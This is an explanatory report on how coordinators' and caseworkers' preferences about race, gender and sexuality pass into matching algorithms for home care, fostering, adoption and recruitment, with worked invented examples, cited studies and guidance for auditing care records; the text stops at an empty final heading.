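# How staff preferences about race, gender and sexuality enter matching algorithms, and how to detect and remove them

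## What a matching system learns from, and what proxy discrimination means

A matching system is software that scores or ranks possible pairings. Home-care agencies use it to match carers with families, fostering services to match children with foster parents, recruiters to match applicants with vacancies, and landlords to match tenants with rooms. Usually the software produces a list and a member of staff picks from it.

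A home-care agency, for example, turns a family's request into a profile that lists the address, hours, tasks, language and any preference about the carer. Each carer also has a profile, which includes their training, location, free hours and past placements. Eligibility rules first remove pairs that can't work, such as when the carer lacks a required certificate or already works on Tuesday mornings. The software then gives each remaining pair a score, a number meant to measure how good the match would be. It sorts the carers by score and shows the top of the list to the coordinator, the employee who handles the match. The coordinator picks a carer, and the agency records the choice.

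A programmer can write the scoring formula by hand, but many systems learn it from past records. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) explains the terms using a parole board that wants to know which prisoners will reoffend. An actuary gathers data on former parolees. The facts available before the decision, such as age and education, are the features. The value to predict, here whether the person was convicted again within five years, is the label. A learning algorithm looks for patterns in these pairs of features and labels and produces a model, which is a function that predicts the label from a new prisoner's features. The board would rather predict reoffending itself, but nobody has a record of that, since some offenders escape conviction and courts convict some innocent people. Reconviction is used in its place, and Tschantz assumes that everyone accepts the substitution.

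A matching agency that trains a model on its own files wants to predict good matches, but uses records of whom the coordinator chose as a substitute. A model's training signal is the past choices, ratings or outcomes it learns to reproduce. If the label is "chosen" or "not chosen", the training signal is the coordinator's behaviour, and a perfect model would imitate the coordinator exactly. The agency could use a better label, such as whether the placement lasted six months, but that label exists only for carers whom a coordinator chose.

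A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The main US employment statute lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin, as Swisher sets out in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*; other laws add disability, sexual orientation and more. A proxy is any other feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a first name does about sex or a postcode does about race.

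### One field, three preferences

The entry "preferred carer: female" in a request record could have three different origins. The client's daughter may have stated a preference for a woman because her mother does not want a man to bathe her. Or nobody asked for a woman, but the coordinator assumed that a woman of 84 who needs help with washing would want a female carer. Or the coordinator may simply like to send women, perhaps because of a complaint about a male carer years ago, perhaps for no reason the coordinator could give.

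The second and third are both staff preferences, since the client expressed nothing in either case. The difference between them matters for repair. Staff can call the client to check an assumption about them, and it may turn out to be right. A coordinator's own liking isn't about the client, so no answer from the client could confirm it.

The database stores the same word for all three. An empty field is also ambiguous, because the family may have no wish, nobody may have asked, or a wish made by telephone may never have been recorded in the file. Many staff preferences are never entered in any field and show up only in who received the placement.

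No-request cases, the matches in which the client expressed no wish about the attribute in question, should be examined separately because stated preferences cannot explain a pattern there. The running example is an invented agency with 2,000 past requests on file. In 1,500 of them, the family left carer gender blank. Each of those requests had five equally suitable carers, exactly one of them a man. Coordinators who were indifferent to gender would have given men about 300 of these placements, but men received 120.

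No single placement in that file looks odd. With four women among five candidates, a woman is the ordinary result, and any coordinator could defend any one decision. The pattern appears only across the whole file, which is what a model trains on. The example assumes that the men were just as suitable, which a real auditor would have to establish. It also leaves open whether the coordinators disliked sending men or assumed that families would object, since either would produce the same 120.

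### What counts as proxy discrimination

Deleting the gender column before training does not reliably prevent gender discrimination, because other columns carry the same information. The result is called proxy discrimination, a term people use for several different things.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination by two conditions. First, a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms members of a protected group, which US lawyers call disparate impact. Second, the practice is useful to whoever adopts it "at least in part" because it has that effect. Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that works to widen African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, gene variants that strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims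 because members are relatively likely to have a family history of such cancers. The insurer therefore discriminates by proxy on genetic information, even if nobody there has noticed.

The higher price may also fall mainly on African Americans. Prince and Schwarcz nevertheless think this insurer is probably not using the group as a proxy for race, because race is not why membership predicts claims. They reason that membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model included applicants' genetic risk, but would predict them as well as before if it included applicants' race instead.

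The same reasoning applies to the home-care agency. Suppose its model, trained without the gender column, gives lower scores to carers who used to work in construction. If construction work loses its predictive power when the model is retrained with gender included, it was a proxy for gender. It will keep that power if the coordinators avoided former builders of either sex.

Most real features will fall somewhere in between, so the words "at least in part" matter. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, reads the definition more strictly, as covering only features whose predictive power comes entirely from the protected attribute. Her counterexample is a bank whose model uses zip codes to predict loan repayment and so shuts out many Black and Latino borrowers. Zip code tracks race, but it also tracks wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment after the bank controlled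 for race. The strict definition would therefore not count zip code as a proxy, which is a good objection to that definition. Under Prince and Schwarcz's looser wording, zip code counts if some of its usefulness comes from race. The looser wording is the right one for matching records because a carer's job history can carry information about both gender and relevant experience.

Tschantz compared existing definitions of proxy discrimination and found no set of conditions that was clearly necessary and sufficient. He says the term refers to a "cluster of concerns". Three of the contrasts he draws are useful to anyone about to audit a system.

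One distinction is between a feature that could reveal a protected attribute and a feature that the model actually uses. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of face recognition, where an algorithm could probably predict skin colour from the images, but not every system built on those images necessarily uses it to anyone's disadvantage. Similarly, carers' first names would reveal gender very well, but they do no harm in the agency's model if it never receives them. Almost any feature correlates with race or sex to some degree. Tschantz warns that an auditor who looks only at correlations can go "proxy fishing" and flag nearly every column as a proxy.

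Whether a feature counts as a proxy may also depend on why the model uses it. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia will rely on it heavily. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, since it bears directly on the disease. Similarly, a home-care agency might find that more women than men hold a certificate in dementia care. A model that favours the certificate when matching carers to dementia clients may disadvantage men, and the agency may still have to justify that, but the certificate could be useful to the model even if it didn't correlate with gender.

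Redlining is the classic case of intentional proxy discrimination. Financial firms refused to serve mainly African American neighbourhoods in order to keep out African American customers without mentioning race. The insurer in the Facebook example, by contrast, only wanted to predict claims. Tschantz concludes from the literature that intent makes proxy discrimination worse but isn't required for it. US constitutional law is narrower. Hellman cites a 1979 Supreme Court case about a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court would have treated the law as sex discrimination only if the legislature had passed it because of its effect on women, and not merely in spite of it. Hellman points out that on this view machine learning would involve almost no proxies. Intent is therefore a poor starting point for assessing a system that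 learns its preferences from old files.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, finds no settled account of what makes a variable a proxy for race, and objects that developers end up deciding by intuition. Swisher would measure how much a system's output reveals about a person's race or sex, rather than search for individual proxy variables, with a legal presumption of discrimination above some threshold. This would catch combinations of features that seem harmless individually. Applied to a whole matching system, though, it would also flag an agency that only followed families' requests for female carers. To isolate the staff's contribution, the test would have to be limited to cases where families made no request.

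Hellman suggests that calling a feature a proxy, in the sense people care about, means claiming that everyone should treat it as if it were the protected attribute. In practice, if having worked as a builder counts as a proxy for being a man, a rule against former builders needs the same justification as a rule against men, though some such rules may meet that standard.

### Column, proxy and label

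A staff preference can be explicit in a matching system. For example, the model may use a gender column to give men a lower score, or a programmer may have written a rule that does so. Anyone with access to the model can find this kind of preference.

Without that column, the preference can still operate through a proxy. In home care, job history may be one. In fostering, household composition may be another, since the number of adults and their relationship can reveal a good deal about sexual orientation. An entry for two men living as a couple is hardly a proxy, because it nearly states the attribute itself, and Hellman treats features that are part of an attribute separately from features that stand in for it. Removing the obvious proxies may not help much either. Prince and Schwarcz argue that the model will then use less intuitive ones, as long as the attribute predicts the label in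 a way that no neutral data can replace.

Prince and Schwarcz describe an employer for whom height predicts job performance. A model without height data may use a proxy for sex, because sex correlates with height. Once the model has height data, the proxy loses its value. Similarly, if coordinators had passed over men because fewer of them could drive, adding a column for driving licences would make a proxy for sex less useful. But if they simply preferred women, no column could replace the proxy, because there would be no neutral fact behind the preference to record.

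The preference can also be in the label itself, a problem the standard accounts offer limited help with. Prince and Schwarcz's argument assumes correctly labelled training data, and Tschantz sets aside whether the label is a fair substitute for what people want to know. In the invented agency, it is not. The insurer's model accurately predicts claims, but the agency's model would accurately predict only whom its coordinators choose, and a man's "not chosen" label doesn't show how well he does the work. Swisher mentions a health-care algorithm with a related defect. It used past spending as a measure of need and so gave Black patients lower risk scores.

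Removing gender from the inputs does not change such a label. Training still rewards the model for inferring gender, even partially, from the remaining columns, however neutral each one looks. Some of those columns may also reflect past decisions. At this agency, men would have fewer "placements last year" because coordinators chose them less often, even though the column looks like a neutral measure of experience. The model could not reproduce the preference if the remaining features carried no trace of gender, but personnel files rarely meet that condition.

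St George's, a medical school in London, built a system of this kind long before modern machine learning. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes how Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants. It was meant to save work and, the school hoped, to remove inconsistencies between the admissions staff. Franglen studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with their gradings. That figure measured how closely the program copied the staff, so copying any bias in their gradings would have raised it.

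In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school reported that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes the verdict that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. The Commission for Racial Equality investigated and published its report in February 1988. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard's *St Georges medical school* (1988), the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its admissions procedures.

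## How a model learns a preference that no family stated

In each of the invented agency's 1,500 no-request cases, coordinators chose among one man and four women. They selected men in 120 of 1,500 chances (8%) and women in 1,380 of 6,000 (23%). The selection-rate ratio, men's rate divided by women's, is about 0.35. If the coordinators had been indifferent to gender, both rates would have been about 20% and the ratio about 1.

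### From 120 placements to a weight

The conditional logit model is a standard way to learn from choices like these. It gives every carer a score, a weighted sum of the carer's features. It then raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score. A carer's chance of selection is that carer's result divided by the sum of the results for everyone available for the same request. Training searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

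The five candidates in each case were equally suitable, so leave their other features out for now. One weight remains. Call it b, and add it to the man's score. Each woman scores 0, and e^0 is 1, so the four women contribute 4 to the total:

man's chance of selection = e^b / (e^b + 4)

The recorded choices are most probable when this chance equals men's actual share, 0.08. Setting e^b / (e^b + 4) = 0.08 gives 0.92 × e^b = 0.32, so e^b is about 0.348 and b is about −1.06. The value of e^b matches the selection-rate ratio because every request offered the same mix of carers. If the coordinators had been indifferent to carers' gender, b would have been close to 0.

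Whatever the coordinators' reasons were, the software will apply this weight to the next family that leaves the field blank.

### Why ranking turns 8% into 0%

If the software drew a carer at random, using the model's probabilities, men would go on getting 8% of the placements. Matching systems normally rank carers by score instead. The man scores −1.06 and each woman scores 0, so he ranks last of the five on every request. A system that shows the coordinator only the top carer, or the top three, will never include him.

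The size of the bias hardly matters here. If men had received 290 placements instead of 120, chance could explain the gap from an even share of 300. The value of b would then be about −0.04, but the man would still come last every time.

Real candidates rarely tie on everything else, which limits the effect. Suppose the model also learned a weight of 0.2 for each year of experience. To come first, a man would need over five years more experience than the best woman if b is −1.06, but only about eleven weeks more if b is −0.04. The amplification is therefore worst when candidates are otherwise close, and eligibility rules tend to produce shortlists of such candidates.

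### Deleting the gender column

Now suppose the agency deletes the gender column and retrains the model. The files still list past jobs, and 60% of the men but only 5% of the women once worked in building or driving. Across the 1,500 cases, people with such a job in their file appear 1,200 times, and 900 of those appearances (75%) are by men.

This example assumes that the coordinators paid no attention to the job itself. They chose 8% of the 900 men and 23% of the 300 women who had such a job, for an overall rate of 11.8% (141 of 1,200). The rate among candidates without such a job was 21.6% (1,359 of 6,300). A conditional logit model that can use the job but not gender learns a weight of about −0.68 on the job, so former builders and drivers lose points because most of them are men.

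Under ranking, a man who used to be a builder almost never comes first. The other 40% of men are indistinguishable from women without such a job, and they come first about 21% of the time. Overall, men get about 8% of the top recommendations. Deleting the column helped, since men would otherwise have got none, but it only brought them back to the share the coordinators gave them. It also put women who used to drive vans at a disadvantage, because the model ranks them below the others too, although the coordinators had nothing against them.

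That result uses a single proxy. Each additional column that carries information about gender lets the model single out more of the remaining men, and their share falls back towards zero. First names are the obvious example. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruitment at the Danish firm Jobindex, used them to infer candidates' gender.

Gender cues are harder to remove from free text. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles, balanced between men and women, each with a short biography. They used nine models to turn the biographies into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and trained a classifier to predict each applicant's gender from the profile. With the full biographies, it was right 96.9% to 99.5% of the time, depending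 on the embedding model. With names, pronouns and titles removed, it was still right 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) also reports better-than-chance predictions of applicants' gender from letters, even after an attempt to neutralise the subtler cues.

These figures measure what a model could recover, but a matching model will learn to recover gender only if that helps it predict the label, as it does here with coordinators' choices. More thorough cleaning can also work. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) used the same synthetic profiles in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, with scores deliberately lowered for women. One of their methods finds words that influence the predicted score but have little to do with the job, deletes them and retrains the model. They report that reducing gender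 information in this way, or during training, effectively kept the system from reproducing the penalty.

### Experiments with and without the protected attribute

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CONFIT V2*, made the comparison on real recruitment decisions. Their system turns each résumé and each job advert into an embedding and scores a pair by how similar their embeddings are. It was trained on a hiring company's decisions to accept or reject candidates for interview. The team normally removes gender from the résumés. For this test they restored it to the roughly 15% of résumés where candidates had volunteered it, then counted the men in the top ten for each job.

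Including gender raised men's share of the top ten from 70.4% to 75.6%. The team also trained a version with harder negative examples, which were résumés that an earlier model had ranked near the top for a job but that training treated as mismatches. In that version, men's share rose from 66.7% to 69.7%. Men had supplied 72% of the résumés used in training, so a share of 70.4% proves little by itself. An auditor would need to know how many qualified women there were for each job. The rise from 70.4% to 75.6% is more informative, because it came from adding gender data on roughly one résumé in seven.

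Yu and colleagues also read 30 pairs that the system had wrongly ranked near the top. In 43% of them, they attributed the rejection to reasons that appeared in neither the résumé nor the advert. Some of those reasons may have been staff preferences and others may have been legitimate, and training a model on the rejections means training it to predict both. The paper on the successor system, *ConFit v3* (2026), again describes removing gender, names and ages, and still advises against real-world use without further correction for bias.

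Simulated files can show who the best candidate was, which real files seldom do. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (Wang, Saillet and colleagues, 2025) simulated 5,000 recruitments with five candidates each. Every candidate had five measures of ability, five traits open to discrimination, and five other variables that correlated with those traits at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. In some scenarios, recruiters moved candidates with traits they disfavoured to the bottom of the ranking. In another, candidates underperformed because of stereotypes about their group. The study created 100 datasets for each setting, trained five common algorithms on them, and checked how often each algorithm picked the candidate with the most ability.

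Algorithms trained on unbiased choices were right about 97% of the time. Training on biased choices lowered accuracy to about 55% in the worst cases. Under the heaviest bias, removing the traits improved predictions by around 25% when the other variables were only weakly correlated with them, but made almost no difference when the correlation was 0.8.

This happened because logistic regression, a simple model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes, shifted weight onto the correlated variables when the traits were removed. With the traits included, it had given those variables little weight. Wang and colleagues report these weights for the underperformance scenario, but their conclusion about correlated variables is general. They add that a correlation of 0.8 is very rare in practice. The building-or-driving job in the invented agency correlates with gender at about 0.6, which they would call strong.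 Several weaker columns could together have the same effect, so checking columns one at a time can miss the problem.

### How a blank field becomes a preference

The model can learn a preference from the coordinators' choices. A preference can also enter through the client's data, when someone has to decide what an empty field means.

Many learning algorithms can't handle empty fields, so a programmer fills them in, often with the average or the most common answer. Suppose 500 families stated a preference, 450 for a woman and 50 for a man, and 1,500 left the field blank. Filling the blanks with the most common answer adds 1,500 requests for a woman that no family made. If a woman is coded as 1 and a man as 0, filling them with the average gives each of those families a value of 0.9, nearly as strong as an actual request for a woman. Both methods treat the families who answered as typical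 of those who didn't. But families who care about the carer's gender are more likely to fill in the field, so their answers are a poor guide to what the other families want.

Staff can also set the default themselves. An intake form may open with "female" already selected, or a coordinator may fill the field with a guess. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a similar problem in recruitment. A recruiter may try to satisfy a client's assumed bias, "real or not", and the recruiter's version of the requirements then affects every later evaluation of the candidates. None of the three measures against bias that the study examined addressed this problem. Even a neutral scoring model would score carers against a preference that the coordinator had guessed.

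A third method is to infer a client's tastes from those of similar clients, as shopping and film sites do. The software finds families that match the new one in age, address and care needs, and assumes that the new family will like the carers those families liked. In home care, accepting a carer usually counts as liking them, but families can only accept the carers a coordinator sends. If coordinators mostly sent women to families in one district, the software will infer that a new family there prefers women.

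On the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel, an inferred preference overrode even an explicit answer. BuzzFeed News reported on an Arab woman who had told the app she had no preference about ethnicity, but the one match it sent her each day kept appearing to be Arab or Muslim. When she complained, customer service explained that the system treated "no preference" as meaning she wouldn't mind seeing the same ethnicity every day, so it sent her people with a strong preference for her own ethnicity. The company had found that users who claim to have no preference still tend to prefer their own group. Dawoon Kang, a co-founder, said the app relied on "empirical data to maximize your connection rate" until it knew enough about the individual.

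Some of what the woman saw came from real stated preferences, since Arab men who asked for Arab women had few to choose from. The rest came from an average over other users, which the app applied to her even though she had said it did not describe her. The only evidence of how common this was is a handful of users' reports, but the company confirmed the mechanism. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to July 2013.

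Kang's defence is reasonable up to a point, because a new user has no history and the app must base its first matches on something else. Her data at least came from the daters' own likes, but a care agency that copied the method would be using its coordinators' choices to guess what families want.

### When the bias does not carry over

An agency can also train its model to predict something other than the coordinator's choice, and this can reverse the result. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), Rambachan and Roth consider a hiring manager who demands higher expected productivity from Black applicants than from white ones. The manager also notices things that aren't recorded in the data, such as how an applicant comes across in person. Fewer Black applicants are hired, and those who are had to be better on the unrecorded qualities. A model trained on the productivity of the people hired will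 therefore predict higher productivity for Black applicants than it would if the manager had been fair. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

A second invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose coordinators can judge from a conversation how likely a carer's placement is to last six months, and nobody writes the judgement down. The chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% among men and women alike. Coordinators place women whose chance is at least 60%, but men only if it is at least 80%. A model that knows nothing but the carer's gender would then make these predictions:

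| What the model predicts | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the placement lasts, trained only on carers who got one | 80% | 90% |
| Whether the coordinator places the carer | 40% | 20% |
| Whether the coordinator places the carer and the placement lasts, trained on all carers | 32% | 18% |

Men and women are equally good in this example, yet the first model ranks men higher and the other two rank women higher. Rambachan and Roth prove that, in general, as the decision-maker becomes more biased against a group, the first kind of model becomes more favourable to that group and the other two become less favourable.

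Rambachan and Roth also simulated it with records of over 350,000 police searches in New York. Biased police search the disfavoured group more often, so the selection runs the other way, but the same logic applies. They created datasets with different amounts of bias by selectively treating some searches as if they had never happened. As the bias against African Americans grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband classified fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models that predicted either the search itself or a search that found contraband classified more African Americans in that half.

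An agency shouldn't rely on the reversal to cancel its coordinators' bias, because the reversal depends on coordinators holding men to a higher standard. If they skipped most men without assessing them, the men they did place would be no better than average, and the outcome data would give men no advantage. The proof also assumes that nobody's bias affects the outcome, but a placement may end early because the coordinator told the family to expect trouble with a man or gave him the hardest clients. Rambachan and Roth also set aside the problem of small samples, and 120 placed men is not many. If the agency deletes the gender column and the other features only partly reveal gender, the effect can go in either direction.

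Even where the reversal does occur, it is an error in men's favour, not a fair result. I still expect an outcome label to be the better choice for most agencies, provided they leave out carers who were never placed. The third row of the table shows what happens when those carers are included. An agency can easily include them by mistake if its spreadsheet enters 0 under "months lasted" for every carer without a placement.

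### Rushed choices and considered ones

How much bias a model picks up may also depend on how quickly staff made their choices. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 people to choose four films from recommendations by strangers. They randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender, so the names were unrelated to the films. Some participants had fifteen minutes to choose, while others had five, with a clock counting down in milliseconds.

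Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, while rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one ranking model on each set of choices. The model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, and the model trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

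In a second experiment, with 753 white men, however, neither the rushed nor the unhurried participants showed statistically significant favouritism, and the estimate was slightly smaller for the rushed ones. Yet the models trained on their choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 and 1.9 places higher. Agan and colleagues explain that individual choices vary for many reasons that nobody records. A model predicts only from the recorded features, so this variation averages out, and a small difference between groups becomes a large part of the difference between predictions. Some of the difference in ranking may also be due to chance, since a model will use an accidental gap between groups as readily as a real one. In either case, an agency could find nothing alarming in its coordinators' choices and still end up with a skewed ranking.

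Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They asked 662 American users how much they wanted to see each post in their News Feed. The feed learns from quick reactions, and it ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts the user wanted to see just as much. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more carefully, showed no detectable gap. A smaller study in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a similar difference between the two systems. The systems also differ in other ways, so the audits support the explanation but don't prove that quick reactions cause the gap.

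For a care agency, the closest comparison is between emergency cover, which a coordinator arranges in minutes, and long-term placements. If the emergency cases show more bias, the agency could leave them out of the training data. But home care is very different from films and Facebook posts, so the agency would have to check its own files first. Leaving out emergency cases also wouldn't remove deliberate bias, because a coordinator who deliberately prefers women will do so however much time they have.

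### From recommendations to new records

Once the system is running, its recommendations affect the records the agency will use to train the next version. Suppose coordinators accept the top recommendation in 80% of no-request cases and choose as they always did in the rest. The system never recommends a man, so men get 8% of the remaining 20%, or 1.6% of all no-request cases. Over 1,500 new cases, that is 24 placements instead of 120.

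A model trained on the new cases learns a b of about −2.73. If the weight on experience stays at 0.2 a year, a man now needs nearly fourteen more years of experience than the best woman to rank first, up from a little over five. The coordinators' preference hasn't changed in this example, but the new records mix their choices with the old model's.

Men's values in the "placements last year" column also fall, which makes that column a better proxy for gender. An agency that switched to an outcome label would have only 24 recent placements from which to learn how men perform.

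The coordinators' preference might also change. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with AI systems amplified participants' own biases significantly more than interacting with other people did.

Agan and colleagues found signs of a similar loop among 104 of their American Facebook users. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users rated as the ones they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the ten they had most recently liked or commented on. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", because the ranking favours one group and people then favour it again when they choose from the ranked list. A system that learns from those likes and comments would start its next round from 59.9% instead of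 44.7%.

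## Finding staff preferences in foster care, adoption and home-care records

Before an agency trains or buys a matching system, an auditor should list every place in its files where a staff preference could appear. Care records have at least six. For each one, the auditor needs to know who made the entry, when, and whether the client had asked for it.

| Record | How a staff preference gets in | What to find out |
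|---|---|---|
| Preference field | A coordinator enters "female" without asking the family | Which user saved the entry, and whether anyone had spoken to the family by then |
| Free-text note | A social worker writes that a couple "might not suit" a child | Whether the note reports the client's words or the writer's opinion |
| "Good fit" rating | A coordinator rates a carer after hearing about a visit | Whether the client or the coordinator chose the rating, and after how many visits |
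| Override | A coordinator passes over the top-ranked carer | What reason the coordinator gave, and whether they wrote it at the time or later |
| Removal from an assignment | A manager takes a carer off a case | Who wanted the change, and what had happened just before it |
| Default weight | A manager or vendor decides how much each factor counts | Who last changed it, when, and on what evidence (clients rarely know that it exists) |

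The time of an entry is often the best clue to whose preference it records. If a coordinator entered "female" during the intake call, the family may well have asked for a woman. If the entry was made three weeks after anyone last spoke to the family, and ten minutes before the coordinator booked a woman, it was more likely the coordinator's idea.

An entry can be unsafe for a matching algorithm to learn from even when it records a client's request. For example, US regulators accused the home-care agency Four Seasons of taking carers off cases to satisfy clients' racial preferences.

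Free-text notes take the most work and are the most likely place for a carer's sexual orientation to appear, since a note may mention a husband or wife even if the database has no field for orientation. If the agency uses a language model to summarise its notes, the auditor should read the originals too, because how the summaries differ from them may depend on the client's gender.

### What a preference record holds

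Care Cloud is scheduling software for care providers. Its manual page on matching, OneAdvanced's *Preferences*, describes a record with four main parts: a type (such as gender, ethnicity or religion), a value, a strength ("I Prefer" or "Must Have") and a start date. Clients and carers can have preferences about each other, so an auditor shouldn't assume that every entry is about a carer.

The manual doesn't describe a field for who asked for the preference or why. The start date is when the preference takes effect, which may not be when someone expressed it. An auditor would have to ask whether the software keeps a separate log of who created each record and when.

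There is also no preference type for sexual orientation. A coordinator who liked to send heterosexual carers could not enter that as a preference, so it would show up only in bookings, notes and ratings.

Gender can also enter when a coordinator creates a booking. The coordinator can mark the booking as gender-specific, based on the tasks involved, and the software then lists only staff of that gender. The coordinator may be following the client's wish, an agency rule about intimate care, or an assumption. Auditors should count the bookings that coordinators marked as gender-specific for clients with no gender preference on file.

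These restrictions also change how men's selection rate should be calculated. Suppose coordinators had restricted 300 of the invented agency's 1,500 no-request cases to women. The 120 men selected would all have come from the other 1,200 cases, making their selection rate in those cases 10% rather than 8%. That is still half the 20% expected if coordinators ignored gender. The agency would need to fix both the restrictions and the coordinators' choices in unrestricted cases. If its training file lists men as available for all 1,500 cases, the model will treat the 300 restricted cases as rejections of men, even though nobody considered a man for them.

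If neither the client nor the carer has any preferences, Care Cloud sensibly shows every carer as "Matched", without inferring what the client wants. But a recorded "I Prefer" works much like a "Must Have", because by default the coordinator sees only staff who meet every preference of both kinds. A man therefore disappears from the default list if the client's record contains even a mild preference for women. The coordinator can switch the filter off and book him, but has to know to do so. On most days, then, even a mild preference that someone guessed keeps men off the list.

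Compatibility ratings can also exclude a carer. If the carer's past time with a client is rated "Poor", the software warns the coordinator when they save a booking. If it is rated "Bad", the software blocks the booking. A client who felt unsafe should be able to rule a carer out. But if a coordinator chose the rating after one awkward phone call, later bookings will not show that the carer could have done the job. The software also shows how often each carer has visited the client, which helps with continuity of care but, like the "placements last year" column, carries earlier choices into new bookings.

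### Default weights at the Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange

Pennsylvania set up its Adoption Exchange in 1979 to find families for children whom counties had struggled to place. A county caseworker registers a child, and the exchange recommends between five and ten families. The caseworker finds out which families are interested and consults a committee before choosing one. Slaugh, Akan and colleagues helped the exchange revise its scoring rule and published the rule in *The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange Improves Its Matching Process*. Few care-matching services have allowed this kind of inspection.

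The original tool compared a form about the child with a form on which the family said what kind of child it would accept. Managers gave 19 of the tool's 76 attributes a high weight of 100 points, 17 a medium weight of 10, and 40 a low weight of 1, so one high-weight attribute counted more than all 40 low-weight attributes together.

To score a family for a particular child, the tool added up the weights of the attributes that applied to that child to get the points possible. The family earned the full weight for a positive answer, half for "will consider" and nothing otherwise. Its score was the points it earned divided by the points possible. Attributes that didn't apply to the child or were unknown counted in neither total.

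Race and gender were both in the high group. There were six items for race or ethnicity and one for gender, but a race item counted only if it applied to the child. A family that didn't want a Black child would lose no points when the tool scored it for a white child. Slaugh and colleagues give an example with a fictitious 13-year-old white girl:

| Part of the forms | Points possible | Points the family earned |
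|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | 100 |
| Race | 100 | 100 |
| Gender | 100 | 100 |
| Special needs | 60 | 40 |
| Other characteristics | 65 | 44 |
| Total | 425 | 384 (90.35%) |

Age, race and gender accounted for 300 of the 425 possible points, or 71%. If this family had not marked white children as preferred, its score would have dropped to 284 out of 425, about 67%. The family lost only 20 points in total for not being approved for a child with infant drug exposure or a history of abuse, both of which the girl had.

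The race and gender fields in this spreadsheet record what families want in a child, so "race: 100" doesn't mean that staff were favouring families of a certain race. This report calls these wishes stated preferences. *Child-Adoption Matching* (Baccara, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2010) used data on children relinquished for adoption and found that prospective parents favoured girls and disfavoured African-American children. Whether an agency may act on a family's wish about a child's race is a separate, legal question.

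The managers, however, set the weight of 100. A family could state on the form that it preferred a white child, but not that this mattered ten times as much as the child's history of abuse. The same spreadsheet row can thus contain a family's preference and a staff judgement about how much that preference should count.

Slaugh and colleagues compared the managers' judgements with outcomes for 1,514 children. They scored outcomes from 0, for a child who reached adulthood without a permanent family, to 1, for a finalised adoption. They then used regression to estimate how each attribute was related to the outcome, holding the others constant. Of the ten attributes most strongly linked to worse outcomes, managers had put only three in the high group and five in the low group. Using foul language was associated with a score 0.118 lower, a slightly larger difference than for a diagnosis of intellectual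 disability, yet managers had given it only a medium weight. After seeing the results, the managers moved almost all the attributes that predicted worse outcomes into the high group.

The child's gender had no significant effect on outcomes, but that doesn't mean gender deserved a low weight. The regression measured which children were hard to place, not whether matches worked better when the child's gender was the one the family wanted. Measuring that would take records of which recommendations succeeded, and the exchange began to track those only as a result of the project.

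#### New ways for preferences to enter

The replacement spreadsheet let users change the weight of any attribute. Coordinators had good reason to want this, because it let them reduce the effect of a label like "fire starter" when a child had received it for something fairly innocuous. But the same feature lets someone raise or lower the weight on race for a single child. An agency with a tool like this should save the weights with every list of recommendations, or an auditor won't be able to tell why a family ranked where it did.

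The revision also changed how the tool scored families with no preference. Under the old rule, a family that answered "either" for gender earned the full 100 points. Under the new rule, a family that asked for a boy scored higher for a boy than a family that answered "either." The exchange made similar changes for age and race.

The new rule was meant to spread recommendations over more families. When Slaugh and colleagues listed the five best families for every child under the old rule, only 7.7% of families appeared on any list. The new rule put 41% more families on the lists, bringing the share to about 11% of the pool. But it disadvantaged flexible families. For a white child, a family open to children of every race could now rank below a family that had asked only for white children.

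These flexible families are the adoption equivalent of no-request cases. If they receive fewer placements, an auditor might suspect the caseworkers, although the scoring rule is at least partly responsible. A model trained on those placements would rank flexible families lower, even if no caseworker disliked them.

Families' answers are not always reliable either. At the exchange, saying yes on the form brought a family more offers, and the family could easily turn down a child by telephone. Slaugh and colleagues therefore warn that families had an incentive to overstate which special needs they would accept. An auditor who confirms that a family gave an answer may still not know whether the family meant it.

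#### Caseworkers' own preferences

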